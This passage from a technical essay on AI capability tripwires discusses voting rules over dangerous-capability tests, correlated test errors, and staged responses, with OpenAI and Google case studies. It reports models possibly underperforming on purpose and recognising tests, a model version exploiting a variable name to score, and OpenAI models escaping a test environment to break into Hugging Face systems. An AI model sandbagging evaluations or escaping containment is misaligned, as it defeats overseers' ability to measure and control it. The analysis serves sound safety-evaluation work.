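The second row suggests that the chance of all the tests missing the capability together is not a reason to act on a single one that fires. When the shared cause is present, no test fires, so lowering k doesn't help. When it is absent, the tests perform better than their averages, so the developer can require more of them to fire. The any-rule is never the best choice in that row, because if a miss is bad enough to justify that rule, applying the safeguards without waiting for tests is even better.

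At the ratio used in most of the earlier examples, where a miss is as bad as ten spurious trips, 2-of-4 remains best in every row. But its average loss per hundred models rises from 7 to 12 spurious trips when both causes are present, so choosing the best k doesn't prevent correlated errors from increasing the loss.

Li and Hai tested how much this matters using 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected items in four tasks, such as judging whether a program was correct. They formed committees from the models and chose k in three ways. A simple majority had a loss of 60.25. Choosing k based on how serious each kind of error is and how often the models make it, while assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for correlation as well reduced it to 50.77. The last two methods gave different values of k in 41 percent of cases, but more than four-fifths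 of the improvement came from considering the seriousness of errors at all. A designer with limited time should probably settle that first. These were AI judges voting on short questions, so the proportions may differ for capability tests.

### Fusion rules for correlated decisions

Decision fusion has a best rule for correlated votes, if the designer knows the correlations. Drakopoulos and Lee (1991), in *Optimum multisensor fusion of correlated local decisions*, derived one version, and Pratas, Marchetti and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments*, write it out for equally good detectors. The rule still trips when the likelihood ratio is high enough, but it no longer gets the probabilities by multiplying p by itself. If j tests have all fired on a capable model, the probability that the next one fires too is

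[p + ρ × (j − p)] / [1 + (j − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two tests' yes-or-no results among capable models. For harmless models, q replaces p, and ρ is the correlation among harmless models. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.2, the first test fires with probability 80 percent, and the next three with probabilities of 84, 87 and 89 percent if all the earlier ones have fired. Multiplying these gives a 52 percent chance that all four fire, compared with 41 percent under independence. The probabilities of mixed results come from adding and subtracting products of this kind.

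This formula is convenient because it needs only one correlation for each status, but it can understate the any-rule's miss rate. Sets of tests with the same individual miss rates and pairwise correlations can still differ in how often all four tests fail at once. In the example where one cause makes all four tests fail, the correlation between any two tests is 0.21 among capable models. With that value, the formula gives the any-rule a miss rate of 2.0 percent, but the true rate is 5.1 percent.

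*Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* accounts for correlated errors by using the correlations within every pair, every triple and so on up to the full set. Four tests need 11 correlations for capable models and another 11 for harmless ones. Ten tests need 1,013 for each.

Plain counting often works well. Pratas and colleagues report that *On the equivalence between likelihood ratio tests and counting rules* (Vergara, 2007) showed counting to be close to optimal for correlated detectors whose detection rate is far above their false-alarm rate. The right k still depends on the correlation. Pratas and colleagues adjust k automatically for a group of radios looking for a free channel. If the group decides that a channel is free, tries to use it and finds it occupied, it has missed a signal. Their method lowers k after too many misses and raises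 it after too many "occupied" verdicts. An AI developer can't adjust k this way, because it may learn of a missed detection only after the harm.

Counting does worse when correlation is strong. Unnikrishnan and Veeravalli (2008), in *Cooperative Sensing for Primary Detection in Cognitive Radio*, simulated nine radios and compared counting with a pairwise rule, which also considers which pairs agree. Counting did better at low correlations, but the pairwise rule did better once the correlation between radios a set distance apart exceeded 0.4. As correlation rose further, counting got steadily worse until it was no better than a single radio, while the pairwise rule improved. The radios' readings were correlated only when a signal was present, so agreement between them was itself evidence of a signal. The pairwise rule lost little when it was given inaccurate radio positions and a wrong correlation,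 so even a rough estimate of correlation may be useful.

### What it takes to estimate the correlation

The calculation requires separate tests of models known to be capable and models known to be harmless. Li and Hai had between 357 and 400 items per task with known answers, and used half for estimation. They still couldn't estimate the correlation for judges that approved or rejected nearly everything.

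For a tripwire, each item tested is a whole AI model. A developer would need 59 capable models for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a cause that keeps the tests from firing 5 percent of the time. Harmless models are easier to find, and 20 of them would give a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a cause that makes the tests fire falsely 5 percent of the time. But 20 models are too few to measure a correlation reliably, since even unrelated tests could easily show a correlation of 0.4 by chance. Successive models from the same company are also too similar to count as separate cases.

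*Distributed detection of a nuclear radioactive source using fusion of correlated decisions* proposes estimating the correlation from the sensors' yes-or-no decisions alone. Its fusion rule detected a source better than the Chair-Varshney rule. But when an AI model's capabilities are unknown, an evaluator could not tell from the decisions alone whether tests agree because they share errors or because they are right.

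A developer will therefore have to do roughly what plant engineers do and choose a plausible range for β based on what the tests have in common. With the four tests, the any-rule misses 0.35 percent of capable models if β is 1 percent and 2.1 percent if β is 10 percent. If the miss rate is acceptable only at the low end of the range, the developer needs different tests.

### Diversity as a defence

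Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the shared property that exposes several items to the root cause. In one of their examples, solids plug the small opening that connects two pressure sensors to a pipe. The solids are the root cause and the shared opening is the coupling factor. Engineers can keep the solids out, which would also prevent failures that affect only one sensor, or give each sensor its own opening.

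Diversity means using different designs, software or staff to remove coupling factors. It works only if the difference is where the cause of failure acts. For example, two different makes of sensor behind the same plugged opening would both fail to detect a change.

Even a mediocre test can be valuable if the shared cause doesn't affect it. Adding a fifth test that detects only 50 percent of capable models, independently of the others, cuts the any-rule's miss rate from 5.1 to 2.5 percent. Adding one that detects 80 percent but is affected by the shared cause barely changes the miss rate. Either test adds some spurious trips.

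Under a k-of-n rule with k of 2 or more, adding a single test outside the shared cause isn't enough, because it can supply only one positive result when the cause makes the other tests miss. Adding one outside test with an 80 percent detection rate turns the 2-of-4 rule into 2-of-5, which still misses 5.3 percent of capable models. With two such tests, a 2-of-6 rule misses 1.9 percent. To bring the miss rate below the floor set by the shared cause, a designer needs at least k outside tests, or a rule that lets one outside test trip the threshold by itself.

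Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because it makes a system more complex and gives maintenance staff more chances to make mistakes. AI testers could likewise make more errors with five unfamiliar methods than with one they know well.

Tests may also be less diverse than they look. Li and Hai found that asking the same language model repeatedly gave almost the same errors each time, with a median correlation of 1.00. Errors were less correlated across openly available models from different families, but the average was still about 0.6. After adjusting for capability and task, they couldn't show that models from the same family were more alike in their errors on bad items than models from different families. So choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

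How much diversity helps also depends on the rule. Under an any-rule, it reduces misses. Under an all-rule, it reduces spurious trips but increases misses, which matters when a route requires more than one ability. In the earlier example with two abilities and one test of each, the all-rule's misses fall from 36 to 20 percent if both tests miss the same models. A designer who is worried about misses and has only a few different methods should use them within each ability's group of tests, where one test can catch what another misses.

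## Why capability tests tend to err together

Tests of the same capability run on the same model, often with the same prompts and tools, and the same team often scores them. Any of these shared factors can make several tests err at once, either by hiding an ability the model has or by suggesting one it lacks.

When a shared cause keeps tests from firing, a k-of-n rule needs at least k unaffected tests to trip, so the all-rule is the most likely to miss a capability. The any-rule is the most prone to false alarms, because a cause that makes tests fire wrongly can trip a k-of-n rule once it affects k of them.

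### Causes that hide an ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do by prompting it well, giving it the right tools and letting it work for long enough. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools or other support often succeed once testers provide that support.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how much the length of a model's work matters. They set much higher limits on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than published evaluations usually do.

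| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

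The first two gains are uncertain by 10 or 11 points either way, and this study used only 12 FrontierMath tasks. The limits for the two software benchmarks less than doubled, so their small gains aren't surprising. The HealthBench result is more informative, because raising the limit more than 600-fold made almost no difference.

A tight token limit can therefore keep some tests below their bounds without affecting others. A model that would score 55 percent on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam with plenty of tokens might score about 43 percent under the usual limits, missing a 50 percent bound on both. This affects the all-rule most, because one test held below its bound is enough to block it. The any-rule is safe only if the limit leaves at least one test unaffected, and in cybersecurity there may be none. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving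 at 50 million tokens.

Newer models usually make better use of a large token allowance, so the understatement may grow. A detection rate that testers estimate on last year's models would then be too high for this year's. Developers can check for this by plotting the score against the number of tokens. If the score is still rising at the limit, they should count the test as unfinished. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for an earlier model, plots scores against reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers), which allows a similar check.

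Refusals also lower scores. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and questions on tests of dangerous knowledge often look like such requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, with a bound of 80 percent. Astra got 38 right (63.33 percent). When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 54 (90.00 percent). Whether this indicator fired therefore depended on how OpenAI scored those 16 questions. The same adjustment raised Astra's scores on three related tests by 4 to 15 points, so refusals were lowering all four scores at once.

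Counting every refusal as a success can overstate ability, since a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. Some of Astra's scores rose sharply under this method, which OpenAI attributes mostly to the model's safety training, not to greater ability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before release, leaves out refused questions. That would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86 percent, which is a fair estimate of ability if the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest.

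Refusals probably affect every test with dangerous subject matter, so even the any-rule can miss the ability unless testers adjust the scores or use a model that doesn't refuse.

A model might also do badly on tests on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra, though this isn't evidence that Astra underperforms. Deliberate underperformance is potentially the worst shared cause of error, because it could affect every test at once, whoever runs them.

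A model has to recognise tests to underperform only in them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether conversations came from real use or from tests in 13 benchmarks. When given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like over 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

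This research shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they score lower when they do, so it is evidence of neither correlated errors nor correlated ability. Some of it may not show recognition either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova in which a standard way of looking for this awareness inside a model mostly picked up the format of the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that when openly available models wrote about being in a test, doing so had little effect on their benchmark behaviour. The same paper also describes evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. That is mildly reassuring for tripwires, although a test of a dangerous capability probably looks like both a safety test and a capability test.

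### Causes that exaggerate an ability

Contamination happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks OpenAI used to assess Astra's cyber ability, covers 41 known software vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new set from 20 vulnerabilities that became public later. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens.

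Memory of those vulnerabilities can't explain the second lead. The perfect score was therefore a valid warning sign, even if contamination inflated it. But the new set avoids only contamination. It covers the same kind of task in the same software, and the same company ran it, so poor elicitation or an unrealistic setting would affect both results. A lead over GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show that Astra exceeds any particular bound, because OpenAI had placed that model below Critical. The new set will also be contaminated once its vulnerabilities enter the training data of later models.

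Three of the four public cyber benchmarks that OpenAI used for Astra rely on known vulnerabilities. If a weaker model passed all three from memory, a rule requiring two or three of the four would trip falsely, and only a rule requiring all four could avoid the error. Models can also pick up clues from the test itself. In one protein-prediction test, OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of the model had used a variable's name to work out how many answers were right.

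A test saturates when models score so near its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this. SRE-Bench is a new benchmark of reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code), and its designers wrote their own programs for it to avoid contamination. Astra solved 99.2 percent of the tasks within four attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 percent.

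A saturated test may still be accurate for the level it was designed for, but it causes errors if a developer keeps using it for a higher level. There it acts like a sensor stuck in the tripped position, which causes the most trouble under the any-rule because a single indicator can trip the threshold. OpenAI retired two saturated tests that it had used for High, the cyber level below Critical. Tests of similar difficulty will probably saturate at about the same time, so a developer may have to replace several at once.

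Most tests are also easier than causing the harm they stand in for. In one assessment, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened (well-defended) web browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. They then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. If it had failed against that release, the first result would have been weak evidence that Astra met a threshold concerning hardened systems.

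As with basic precursors, failing an easy test is stronger evidence of inability than passing it is of ability. OpenAI applies this reasoning to a protein test that is more constrained than designing something new, treating a low score as a possible sign of limited ability. Four question sets can all reach their warning levels for a model that knows a lot but can't help anyone do the work, and the all-rule doesn't prevent that false alarm when all four are easy in the same way.

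### What benchmark correlations show

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* put it at about half for a more varied set of benchmarks, and found a small second factor that separated Anthropic's Claude models from some of their rivals.

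All four show only that abilities are correlated. Epoch AI notes that the correlations depend heavily on which models are included, since almost any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. However, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of just 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge, though it compared some pairs of tests using as few as five models.

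Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of model size from scores on 19 tasks, which was a step towards holding ability fixed. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Ability could still explain the remaining correlation, because models of the same size can differ greatly in how well their developers trained them.

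*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring correlated errors. It analysed more than 4,000 open models and allowed for both a general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark. Some pairs of questions still had related results, even across benchmarks. Either shared flaws in the tests or a narrow skill that both questions require could cause this. Adjusting for noise also changed the top of the ranking most. Only one model in the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed there, though about 90 percent stayed in the top tenth. That is worrying for tripwires, because the models that matter most to them are usually near the top.

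The most useful study for a designer is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format had about twice the effect of sharing a subject on how similarly two benchmarks ranked models (0.28 against 0.14). The clearest divide was between benchmarks graded by a language model and all the others.

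This is evidence that a shared test method affects scores, though the effect may not be error. Writing a full answer and choosing an option take different skills, so some of the effect could reflect real ability. Still, a designer who uses one language model to grade three tests should expect its mistakes to recur in all three.

None of these studies started with models whose dangerous abilities were already known, so a designer can't take a value of β from any of them. But they do give designers a reason to vary the testing method as well as the questions.

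### Choosing indicators that fail differently

A designer can check a proposed set of tests for one ability in three steps:

1. For each test, mark which of the six causes could affect it: weak elicitation, refusals, underperformance, contamination, saturation and easy proxies.
2. For each cause that hides an ability, make sure that at least k tests escape it. For each cause that exaggerates one, make sure that fewer than k tests share it.
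3. If the set fails a check, replace a test with one that escapes the cause in question, then check the whole set again.

Five kinds of evidence are good candidates for the third step.

| Evidence | Causes it mostly escapes | Causes it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model (a version that its developer trained not to refuse) | Refusals | All the others |
| Outside evaluator | The developer's elicitation mistakes; contamination, if the tests are private | Refusals, underperformance, saturation, easy proxies |
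| Expert-led work on a new, realistic task | Contamination, saturation, easy proxies | Refusals, underperformance, limits on time and tools |
| Human uplift trial | Contamination, saturation, some easy proxies | Refusals, underperformance, poor prompting by participants |
| Observed use | Weak elicitation, contamination, saturation, easy proxies, underperformance confined to tests | Refusals |

A helpful-only model is the easiest of these for a developer to use, but the extra training can change its ability. On one protein test, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, which seems sensible. A developer that ran every test only on a weaker helpful-only version would add a new shared cause of error.

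Outside evaluators use their own methods, and their results can differ from the developer's. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts did. Irregular worked without public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, so weaker elicitation may explain part of the difference. An all-rule that required success against hardened targets in both assessments would not have tripped.

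An outside result isn't always a separate indicator. One of OpenAI's tests uses 322 virology questions from SecureBio, and if SecureBio also reported a score on those questions, the two scores should count as one indicator. Outside testers may also have less time. The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't finish its more realistic tests of how easily people can monitor Astra.

Expert-led work deals well with contamination, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. In OpenAI's assessment, the experts could supervise Astra but not give it ideas. This restriction suits a tripwire for attacks a model carries out without human help, but it would understate the danger if the tripwire were for how much a model can help experts.

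Uplift trials are slow, and a developer may have to act before the results arrive. OpenAI is treating Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says laboratory uplift studies may eventually change that conclusion. Participants should have a helpful-only model if the trial is meant to measure what the model could do without safeguards. If the tripwire concerns novices, their poor prompting isn't an error in the trial.

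Observed use is the most realistic evidence of capability, but it usually arrives last. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks. In 2026, AI agents taking a cyber benchmark compromised a third party's systems, an incident that OpenAI says didn't involve Astra. That was strong evidence of ability, but it came at the same time as the harm. A lack of such incidents is much weaker evidence of inability, since safeguards may have blocked attempts and attackers hide what they do.

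Suppose a developer plans a 2-of-4 rule for one cyber ability. The tests are a public benchmark, an outside evaluator's private benchmark, expert-led work on real software, and an uplift trial with realistic tasks. The developer runs them all on a capable helpful-only model so that refusals don't hide its ability. The outside evaluator and the trial's participants don't rely on the developer's prompts, so the developer's elicitation mistakes don't affect the private benchmark or the trial. Only the public benchmark is likely to be contaminated. But both benchmarks are easier than real attacks, so a model could trip the rule by passing them even if it couldn't carry out a real attack.

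Dropping the public benchmark would fix that, but a 2-of-3 rule misses capable models more often (10.4 percent of the time instead of 2.7 in the earlier examples with independent errors). If the developer can afford it, replacing the benchmark with expert-led work by an outside team is better. Only one of the four tests is then easy, and three don't depend on the developer's own prompting.

The new set still fails the check for deliberate underperformance, which could affect all four tests. Only evidence from observed use might avoid this problem, and most of that evidence comes after release. A developer can gather some earlier by letting a small group of staff use the model for ordinary work under close monitoring. OpenAI initially restricted internal use of Astra, then made the model more widely available to staff. If a model shows an ability during monitored work that it didn't show in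 the tests, the developer should investigate before relying on the vote.

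## Using one rule to open a review and another to halt work

A developer can use different rules for different responses to a tripwire. Opening an investigation is far less disruptive than stopping a training run, so weaker evidence can justify it. In a staged design, a sensitive voting rule serves as a screen that triggers a review and minor precautions such as closer monitoring. The developer takes more disruptive steps, such as halting training or postponing a launch, only if more tests come back positive or a separate study confirms the ability.

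In the earlier four-test example, the any-rule was best only if a missed detection was more than about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as needlessly postponing a launch, and a lesser precaution, if needless, is a twentieth as bad as the postponement. A miss is then 200 times as bad as the needless precaution, so one firing test justifies the precaution but not the postponement. If the precaution would prevent only half of the harm, the ratio falls to 100, and one test is not quite enough.

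### The error rates of a screen and a study

If the expensive response requires both a flag from the screen and confirmation from the study, the rates multiply:

Detection rate = D₁ × D₂

Spurious-trip rate = F₁ × F₂

D₁ and F₁ are the screen's detection and spurious-trip rates. D₂ and F₂ are the same rates for the study, among models that the screen has flagged. Together, the screen and the study form an all-rule with two members, so they can't detect a larger share of capable models than the screen does alone.

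Suppose the screen uses the same four tests. Suppose also that the study confirms 90 percent of capable models and wrongly confirms 5 percent of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of the screen's. The table covers 1,000 models, 100 of which have the capability.

| Rule that opens a review | Reviews | Capable models confirmed | Capable models missed | Harmless models wrongly confirmed |
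|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-rule | 409 | 90 | 10 | 15 |
| 2-of-4 | 144 | 88 | 12 | 2 |
| 3-of-4 | 85 | 74 | 26 | 0.2 |

Requiring a confirmation study before halting work makes halts rarer but does not improve safety. With the any-rule, only 24 percent of reviews concern a capable model, compared with 85 percent of confirmations. The study removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also causes nearly all the misses, since the initial screen misses only about one capable model in 600. A 2-of-4 vote with no study would miss fewer than three capable models in 100, though it would trip for 47 of the 900 harmless ones.

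A developer can avoid most of those misses by commissioning two independent studies of the same quality and letting either one confirm the capability. With the any-rule as the screen, misses fall from 10 to about 1 percent of capable models, and false trips rise from 1.7 to 3.4 percent of harmless models.

The protection against spurious trips is weaker when the screen and the study make the same errors. If every harmless model that the study wrongly flags also sets off at least one of the four tests, the screen filters out none of the study's mistakes, and the spurious-trip rate is 5 percent instead of 1.7 percent. A study that reuses the screen's questions or grader is therefore a poor choice for confirmation.

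### While the study is running

A miss at either stage is normally final. If the screen doesn't flag a capable model, nobody commissions the study, and if the study clears a capable model, the developer goes ahead without safeguards. A slow study creates a third way to miss, because a developer that takes no precautions while waiting for the results is treating every flagged model as harmless, however good the screen was.

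Precautions during the wait close that gap. Let P be the probability that a flagged model has the capability, H the expected harm from leaving a capable model unprotected for a week, and c the weekly cost of the precautions. If the precautions would prevent all of the harm, they are worthwhile when

P × H > c

Under the any-rule, P is 24 percent, so H must be at least about four times c. If the developer knows that exactly one of the four tests fired, P is 1 percent and H must be about 100 times c. It makes sense to scale the precautions to the number of tests that fired, with extra monitoring for one and access restrictions as well for two.

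Waiting for the study is a large burden even when the precautions are light. If the study takes eight weeks, the 409 reviews in the table require almost 3,300 weeks of precautions, about three-quarters of them for harmless models. Opening reviews under the 2-of-4 rule would cut the total to about 1,150 weeks but would miss two more of every 100 capable models.

A slow study may also test an older model than the one being assessed. When Google assessed whether Gemini 3 Pro could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, it considered preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial with novices. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the trial had used earlier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results are useful evidence about how advice turns into practical success, but they can't rule out an ability that only the newer model has.

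### Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 is an example of a staged response, which began just after an unrelated emergency. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not among them. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on work that could execute code or reach the internet, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. After the incident, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

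On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. It had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the precautions, which included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection for the model's weights and monitoring of all of Astra's agentic work. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release, and that this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk.

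On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, was also on hold. Smaller runs continued, to test the safeguards and collect evidence about how the models behaved.

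**28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large run under its new safety and security requirements, though it still held back some smaller experimental runs.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. By then, OpenAI had evidence beyond benchmark scores. Astra had broken into a hardened browser. It had also found flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

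OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company was monitoring all of the model's tool use for unauthorised actions, which took significant computing power. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work.

Confirmation took 25 days. If OpenAI had waited for it before tightening controls, staff would have used a Critical model under the older controls during that time. The early precautions probably also shortened the delay, because the safeguards were already built and OpenAI could release Astra two days after confirming the level.

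OpenAI's condition for restarting the large training run was better safeguards. The run restarted before the confirmation, so OpenAI can't have been waiting for tests to show that Astra was harmless. Requiring better safeguards is a sensible way to end a halt when the model probably has the capability, since more testing would only make that clearer. But the developer then has to show that the safeguards work, and they can also fail.

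### Separating the tripwire's costs from the incident's

It would be easy to count everything OpenAI paused that summer as the price of its tripwire. Some of it would have happened anyway.

| Cost | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Immediate halt to research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face incident |
| Pause in Astra work that didn't meet the stricter controls | Tripwire |
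| Monitoring of all Astra's tool use, beyond training and evaluation | Tripwire |
| Hold on the largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Delayed release and restricted access to cyber abilities | Tripwire |

OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the incident, even though the pause covered some training of Astra. The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute to one cause, because the August statement gives both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

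The tripwire also accounts for only part of the monitoring overhead, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and tool-based evaluations of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tripwire extended this requirement to everything else Astra does with tools.

The length of the release delay is also unclear. Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement, but OpenAI had not set a launch date, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. OpenAI also warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including defending computer systems and long tasks with no obvious link to security.

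Competition makes it harder for a company to accept a halt. The Next Web doubted that the pause would survive commercial pressure, and noted that Anthropic had withdrawn a similar pledge in February, arguing that stopping while rivals race makes the world less safe. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one. This strengthens the case for staging, because a company is more likely to honour a tripwire that first triggers a few weeks of tighter security than one that stops all work at the first warning.

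### Google's alerts

Google's alert thresholds already work as a first stage, because reaching one opens an assessment. In the February 2025 version of the framework, an alert threshold was tied to a set of evaluations. In the April 2026 version, it can also be based on expert assessments and other information, which makes the alert better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and, in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro all reached Google's cyber alert threshold. Each time, Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's disclosures, lists that model as having reached the alert threshold too. Google kept its cyber mitigations in place throughout.

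These early warnings weren't necessarily false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest why it triggered the alert without reaching the critical level. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the older version of Google's main cyber benchmark, but none of the 13 in the newer version from start to finish. Further progress would therefore show up mainly in the newer set.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At first Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but after further analysis concluded that it hadn't. In September 2025 Google revised its framework to consider how much additional harm a model would be expected to cause in the world, instead of mainly its capability in isolation. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, even though it did notably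 better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark.

There is a good case for the revision, because Google found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were mostly accurate but lacked the detail and novelty that a poorly resourced attacker would need. But when one model triggers an alert and a stronger successor does not, the change will look suspicious, whatever the reason. Google kept the mitigations anyway, which is the best answer to that suspicion because it meant the company gained little from the revision.

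### Alarms that sound too often

Hospitals have studied repeated alarms for much longer than AI developers have. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (Bonafide et al., 2015) used video to measure how quickly 36 nurses responded to patient monitor alarms. About 87 percent of the alarms in intensive care, and 99 percent on the ordinary ward, required no action. The more of these a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. The study was observational, so busy shifts could explain some of the effect.

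Another hospital study compares a single-indicator trigger with a combined one. Britain's National Early Warning Score gives each vital sign, such as pulse or breathing rate, between 0 and 3 points and adds them up. Under the original guidance, a nurse called a doctor if the total reached 5 or if any single sign scored 3. Jarvis and colleagues (2015) used past patients' records to measure the effect of adding the single-sign trigger in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores for a single vital signs parameter*. The trigger increased doctors' workload by 40 percent but raised the number of serious outcomes detected by only 3 percent, from 2.99 to 3.08 per day. Per unit of work, it therefore detected about a thirteenth as many serious outcomes as the total alone.

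That is strong evidence against sending a doctor whenever one sign looks bad, but weaker evidence against a less demanding response, such as having a nurse check the patient again soon. Hospital staff also measure a patient's vital signs several times a day, so they can catch a deteriorating patient at the next round. An AI developer that ignores one worrying test may not test again until it has a new model.

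A developer that gets too many alarms can raise the alert bound, but repeated increases can eventually put the bound above the critical level. Suppose a test has a critical level of 100 points and an alert bound of 60, and each new model scores 8 points more than the last. After each alarm, the developer concludes that the model isn't dangerous yet and sets the bound 10 points above that model's score.

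| Model's score | Bound at the time | Alarm? | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 60 | Yes | 74 |
| 72 | 74 | No | 74 |
| 80 | 74 | Yes | 90 |
| 88 | 90 | No | 90 |
| 96 | 90 | Yes | 106 |
| 104 | 106 | No | 106 |

The last model passes the critical level without triggering an alarm, even though every earlier conclusion is correct, including that a model scoring 96 is still below 100. The mistake is to make the bound depend on the latest model instead of the distance to the critical level.

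A ceiling like the one on the reactor's set point prevents this. The bound should never exceed the critical level minus the most a model might gain before the next assessment, which here is 100 − 8, or 92. With that limit, the models scoring 96 and 104 both set off an alarm. The developer would have to lower the ceiling if progress sped up or if it tested less often. Google says it may test more frequently or adjust its alert thresholds if faster progress makes the safety buffer inadequate.

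Applied strictly, Google's condition that the model must still be distant from the critical level would also forbid the last increase in the table. This condition is weak because the framework doesn't give a number for "distant". Replacing a test that is no longer useful is safer than raising its bound. For Google's cyber alert, the replacement could be a bound on the newer challenges, set low enough that a model would reach it well before the critical level.

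### When confirmation is inconclusive

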